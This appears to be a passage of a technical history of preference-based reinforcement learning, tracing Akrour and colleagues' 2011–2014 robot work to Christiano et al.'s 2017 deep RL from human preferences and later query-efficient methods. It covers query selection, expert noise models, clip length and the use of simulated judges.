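Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag considered the exponential growth in the number of states the main limitation. They planned to use quad-trees, which divide a region further only where more detail is useful. A robot could then use many states close to a wall and a single state for open floor.

The follow-ups used simpler methods. *APRIL* (2012) kept the clustering, and for a robot test in 2013 the team defined 16 states by hand. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour and colleagues' learner needed 30 judgments to reach a goal in a grid of only 25 squares. They blamed another weakness of the histogram, its failure to show which squares are next to each other.

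*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses a neural network instead of clusters. The network computes a reward from what the robot observes and does at each moment, and the sum of these rewards is the score for a stretch of behavior. The network can give similar readings similar rewards without anyone having to choose a threshold, but it needs hundreds or thousands of comparisons. Like the histogram, the sum is limited because it doesn't depend on the order of events.

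### How long to train between demonstrations

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag set the number of search rounds between demonstrations by hand. If the search is too short, the expert sees poor candidates, and if it is too long, the robot spends many runs optimizing an estimate that may be wrong.

*Programming by Feedback* gives a partial answer, which is to improve the candidate until its selection score stops rising. This took fewer than ten steps and was repeated from ten starting points. But in most of the tests the learner used a model of what each action does, so extra steps required computing time rather than robot runs.

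Christiano and colleagues trained the policy while people were still comparing its behavior. They still had to choose how often to ask for comparisons, and they asked about half as often once training had run twice as long. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, their program for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

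Recent methods still require the user to set the schedule of questions. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for robot manipulation, takes the feedback frequency and the number of questions per session as inputs. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise fixes the interval between questions and the total question budget in advance.

### Judging part of a run

An expert who ranks a 2,000-step run low may have disliked only a few seconds of it. To identify those seconds, "Preference-based Policy Learning" proposed future work on multiple-instance learning, which treats a run as a collection of fragments and tries to work out which ones explain the judgment. The team repeated this plan in 2012, 2013 and 2014. In the 2014 paper, they imagined the robot asking whether the person disliked "my dancing or my running".

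Christiano and colleagues instead showed people only clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair. Each simulated robot task used 700 human comparisons and each Atari game 5,500, which took people between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. The authors themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They estimated that they needed about 100 times as many comparisons as the 2012 and 2014 papers, but less than 10 times as much human time.

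Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was going on. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. This length didn't suit every task. With human feedback, their program never got past the first level of the game Qbert, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing.

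Clips make judging quicker, but they don't show the learner which part of a long run mattered. It is also unclear what people are judging when they compare clips. For example, one clip might show a robot dawdling near the exit of a maze, and another a robot far away but heading the right way. Someone who adds up the rewards within each clip may prefer the first, while someone who judges by regret, or how far each robot falls short of the best possible behavior, will prefer the second.

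*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that trained people to judge either by regret or by adding up rewards. When the learner also assumed regret, training people to judge by regret led to near-optimal behavior more often than a control condition did. Training them to add up rewards gave comparatively poor results. The instructions to the expert can therefore matter, as can the length of the clip.

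*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) includes a setting with even smaller fragments, in which the judge compares two actions in the same state. This is close to what Cheng and colleagues did in 2011. The benchmark's judge is a formula that uses each action's value under the best possible policy, whereas a human judge would have to guess how the rest of the run would go.

### Choosing what to show

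The 2011 selection score needs a weight α for its exploration term. In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues replaced the score with the expected utility of selection, a criterion that doesn't need α.

A few rankings leave many weight vectors w possible. Under each of them, the expert would keep the better of the candidate u and the best run so far, u*. The criterion is the average quality of the run the expert keeps:

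$$\text{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max(w \cdot u,\; w \cdot u^*)\right]$$

Suppose three weight vectors are equally likely, and the best run so far scores 5 under each. A safe candidate that scores 5.5 under each has an expected utility of selection of 5.5. A risky candidate that scores 9, 3 and 1 averages only 4.3. But the expert would keep the old run in the two bad cases, so the risky candidate's expected utility of selection is (9 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 6.3, and the robot shows that one.

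Averaging over every possible w is intractable with many states. The robot therefore solves the ranking problem twice for each candidate, once as if the expert had preferred the candidate (giving w⁺) and once as if the expert had preferred the old run (giving w⁻). It weights each case by the inverse of the objective value F, as a rough substitute for its probability:

$$\text{AEUS}(u) = \frac{w^+ \cdot u}{F(w^+)} + \frac{w^- \cdot u^*}{F(w^-)}$$

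In the earlier wall-following example, the 2011 score favored candidate Y, the unexplored passage, only if α was large enough. With C = 100, the setting in *APRIL*, Y gets about 0.72 and candidate X about 0.33, so the robot shows Y. The unknown state previously had a weight of 0 in both cases, but assuming that Y wins now gives it a positive weight.

On the car and cancer treatment problems, the *APRIL* algorithm matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 judgments from an emulated expert. Inverse reinforcement learning took about seven rounds on the first problem and two on the second. CMA-ES, a standard evolution strategy, didn't catch up on either.

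Fifteen judgments is a small number, but *APRIL* doesn't compare its criterion with the 2011 selection score, so it's unclear how many judgments the new criterion saved. The approximation also gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. In an artificial test with 10 to 100 dimensions, picking candidates at random became more competitive at the higher end, and the 2011 robots had up to 1,000 states.

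*APRIL* does not prove that its approximation is close to optimal. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives guarantees for a different method, covering both the losses during learning and the final policy. One version of that method picks informative comparisons in batches, so several people can answer at once.

Nabail and colleagues returned to something closer to the 2011 sum. They add a bonus to the expected reward, but base it on uncertainty in the learner's own models rather than on how different a run is from the archive. The method tunes the bonus weights automatically. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it succeeded earlier than the methods they compared it with in most cases.

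### When the expert makes mistakes

*APRIL* assumed that the expert made no errors, but the team dropped this assumption after trying *APRIL* on a robot. In *Interactive Robot Education*, they introduced a noise model that they used again in *Programming by Feedback*. Let z be the true difference in quality between two runs. If z is larger than a threshold δ, the expert always picks the better run. Below δ, the probability of picking the better run falls linearly to 50% at z = 0.

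The robot doesn't know δ, and it may change from one judgment to the next as the person gets tired or rethinks the task. The model therefore treats δ as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum M. Averaging over these values gives, for differences smaller than M,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \log\frac{M}{z}\right)$$

An expert is right about 80% of the time when z is a quarter of M, and 92% when it is half of M. A larger M means a less competent expert.

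The team then used the 25-square grid to vary both the emulated expert's actual M and the value the learner assumed. Akrour and colleagues wrote on their conference poster that "computer distrust increases the expert mistakes". A learner that underestimates the expert learns less from each answer, so it improves slowly and keeps showing poor runs. These are hard to tell apart, so the expert makes more mistakes. A learner that trusts the expert more soon shows runs that are easier to rank.

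This effect is plausible, but the assumed M was never smaller than the true one, so the results don't show what happens when the learner overestimates the expert's reliability. The emulated expert also followed the same noise model as the learner, in which close comparisons are error-prone.

People also make careless mistakes, even when the choice is obvious. The noise model treats errors as impossible once the difference exceeds M, so one such mistake can permanently rule out the right weights. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by assuming that every answer had a 10% chance of being random.

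### Physical robots

In 2013 the team trained an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, to drive up to another robot with its lights on. This was a simplified version of docking in a swarm. After each 80-step run, the expert put the robot back at the start and triggered its front sensors for "better" or its back sensors for "worse".

Akrour and colleagues repeated the training five times, and the robot reached its goal after five judgments every time. The authors acted as the experts, and in one run one of them mistakenly preferred a demonstration in which the robot spent much less time at the goal. The robot learned a bad policy from this and recovered one judgment later.

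The test avoided the thousands of trial runs that the 2011 method would have needed, and nearly all the time went into demonstrations. But the team avoided those runs by giving the robot hand-made states and a ready-made model of what its five actions would do. The 2011 method was meant for situations where neither is available.

*Programming by Feedback* includes a test on the Nao, a humanoid robot, which learned to reach a target position such as a raised hand. Over five runs, it needed an average of 10 judgments with 13 states and 24 with 20 states. In the larger problem, the target was also at least ten actions away instead of five. The robot estimated the effects of its actions from 1,000 random trials. The poster describes the training as "in-situ", but the paper's main text doesn't specify who gave the feedback, so the test is weak evidence about human judges.

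More recent methods try to learn the missing model. Nabail and colleagues train one from scratch while the robot acts, and plan using runs the model predicts. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) goes further and collects preferences over predicted runs. This could greatly reduce wear on a physical robot, but the expert would be judging behavior that the robot may not be able to reproduce. *SENIOR* includes four real-world tasks and six simulated ones.

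None of this tests the original idea of judging a swarm as a group. Akrour and colleagues trained a single robot or controller in each of their 2012 to 2014 papers, so their 2011 experiment with two simulated robots remains the team's closest attempt.

### The line to RLHF

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues trace modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning. They say two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, introduced it independently in 2011. The name RLHF came later, in work on language models. Researchers often cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as a founding work of RLHF, although it used the older name.

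The link between the 2011 and 2017 papers is less direct. Christiano and colleagues list the 2011 paper among earlier studies of learning from human ratings or rankings, but say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as the 2012 and 2014 papers. They took their way of asking for feedback mostly from 2012 work by another group, Wilson and colleagues, which already used comparisons of short clips.

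They also describe the 2012 and 2014 methods as relying on hand-coded features. That description is accurate for some of the 2014 tests, but *APRIL* (2012) built its features from the robot's log, as the 2011 method did.

Christiano and colleagues did not adopt *APRIL*'s method of choosing questions. Instead, they trained several reward networks and asked about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, found that it made results worse on some tasks, and wrote that it would be better to choose questions by the expected value of the answer, citing *APRIL*.

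### How many judgments, and whose?

In November 2024, Akrour said that deep preference-based methods need more than 500 judgments, orders of magnitude more than earlier methods that actively choose what to show the user. Akrour considered this unrealistic for one user and said that most research relies on simulated users. Christiano and colleagues had divided the judgments among several contractors, which doesn't work if the goal is to learn what one person wants.

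Christiano and colleagues calculated that 5,000 judgments cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so reducing the number of judgments further would bring diminishing returns. That makes sense if anyone can judge the task, but it doesn't help with Akrour's current project on crop management, where farmers may differ in how they weigh yield against water and fertilizer, so a hired stranger can't answer for them.

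Akrour also discussed two attempts to reduce the number of judgments. One has the robot explore as many different states as possible before asking for any judgments, much like the 2011 initialization. It improved efficiency on several simulated walking tasks. The other asks only about recent behavior, on the grounds that the learner doesn't need to know how the user would rate everything.

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows some progress in reducing the number of judgments needed. *PB²* (2025) uses just 4 to 20 questions, but on small navigation problems. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also report competitive results with few questions. Nabail and colleagues still describe efficient use of human feedback as a challenge for harder tasks, so Akrour's assessment seems to hold for those.

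The reliance on simulated judges has changed less. Nabail and colleagues compute the judge's answers from the true reward. *PB²* uses a similar method, but its simulated judge answers at random when two runs are nearly equal. This imitates uncertainty over close calls, but not careless errors or different tastes. The 2026 papers on imagined runs and on comparing actions also use synthetic answers in their tests.

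It's unclear how much this matters. In the 2017 robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they were better because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. But each human result came from a single training run, and an author gave the feedback on two of the tasks.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives a more direct example of people disagreeing with the true return. Five volunteers compared clips of robot behavior, and for some pairs most of them preferred the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. A judge that always follows the true return would have chosen the other clip. The volunteers could see the returns on screen as a tiebreaker, so the study may understate how often people would disagree with them.

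Simulated people can also be too easy to learn from. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), language models standing in for people exaggerated their edits to texts, which made their preferences easier to infer. Writing differs greatly from robotics, but if simulated judges of robots also reveal their preferences more clearly than people do, a method that needs 20 of their answers may need many more from a person.
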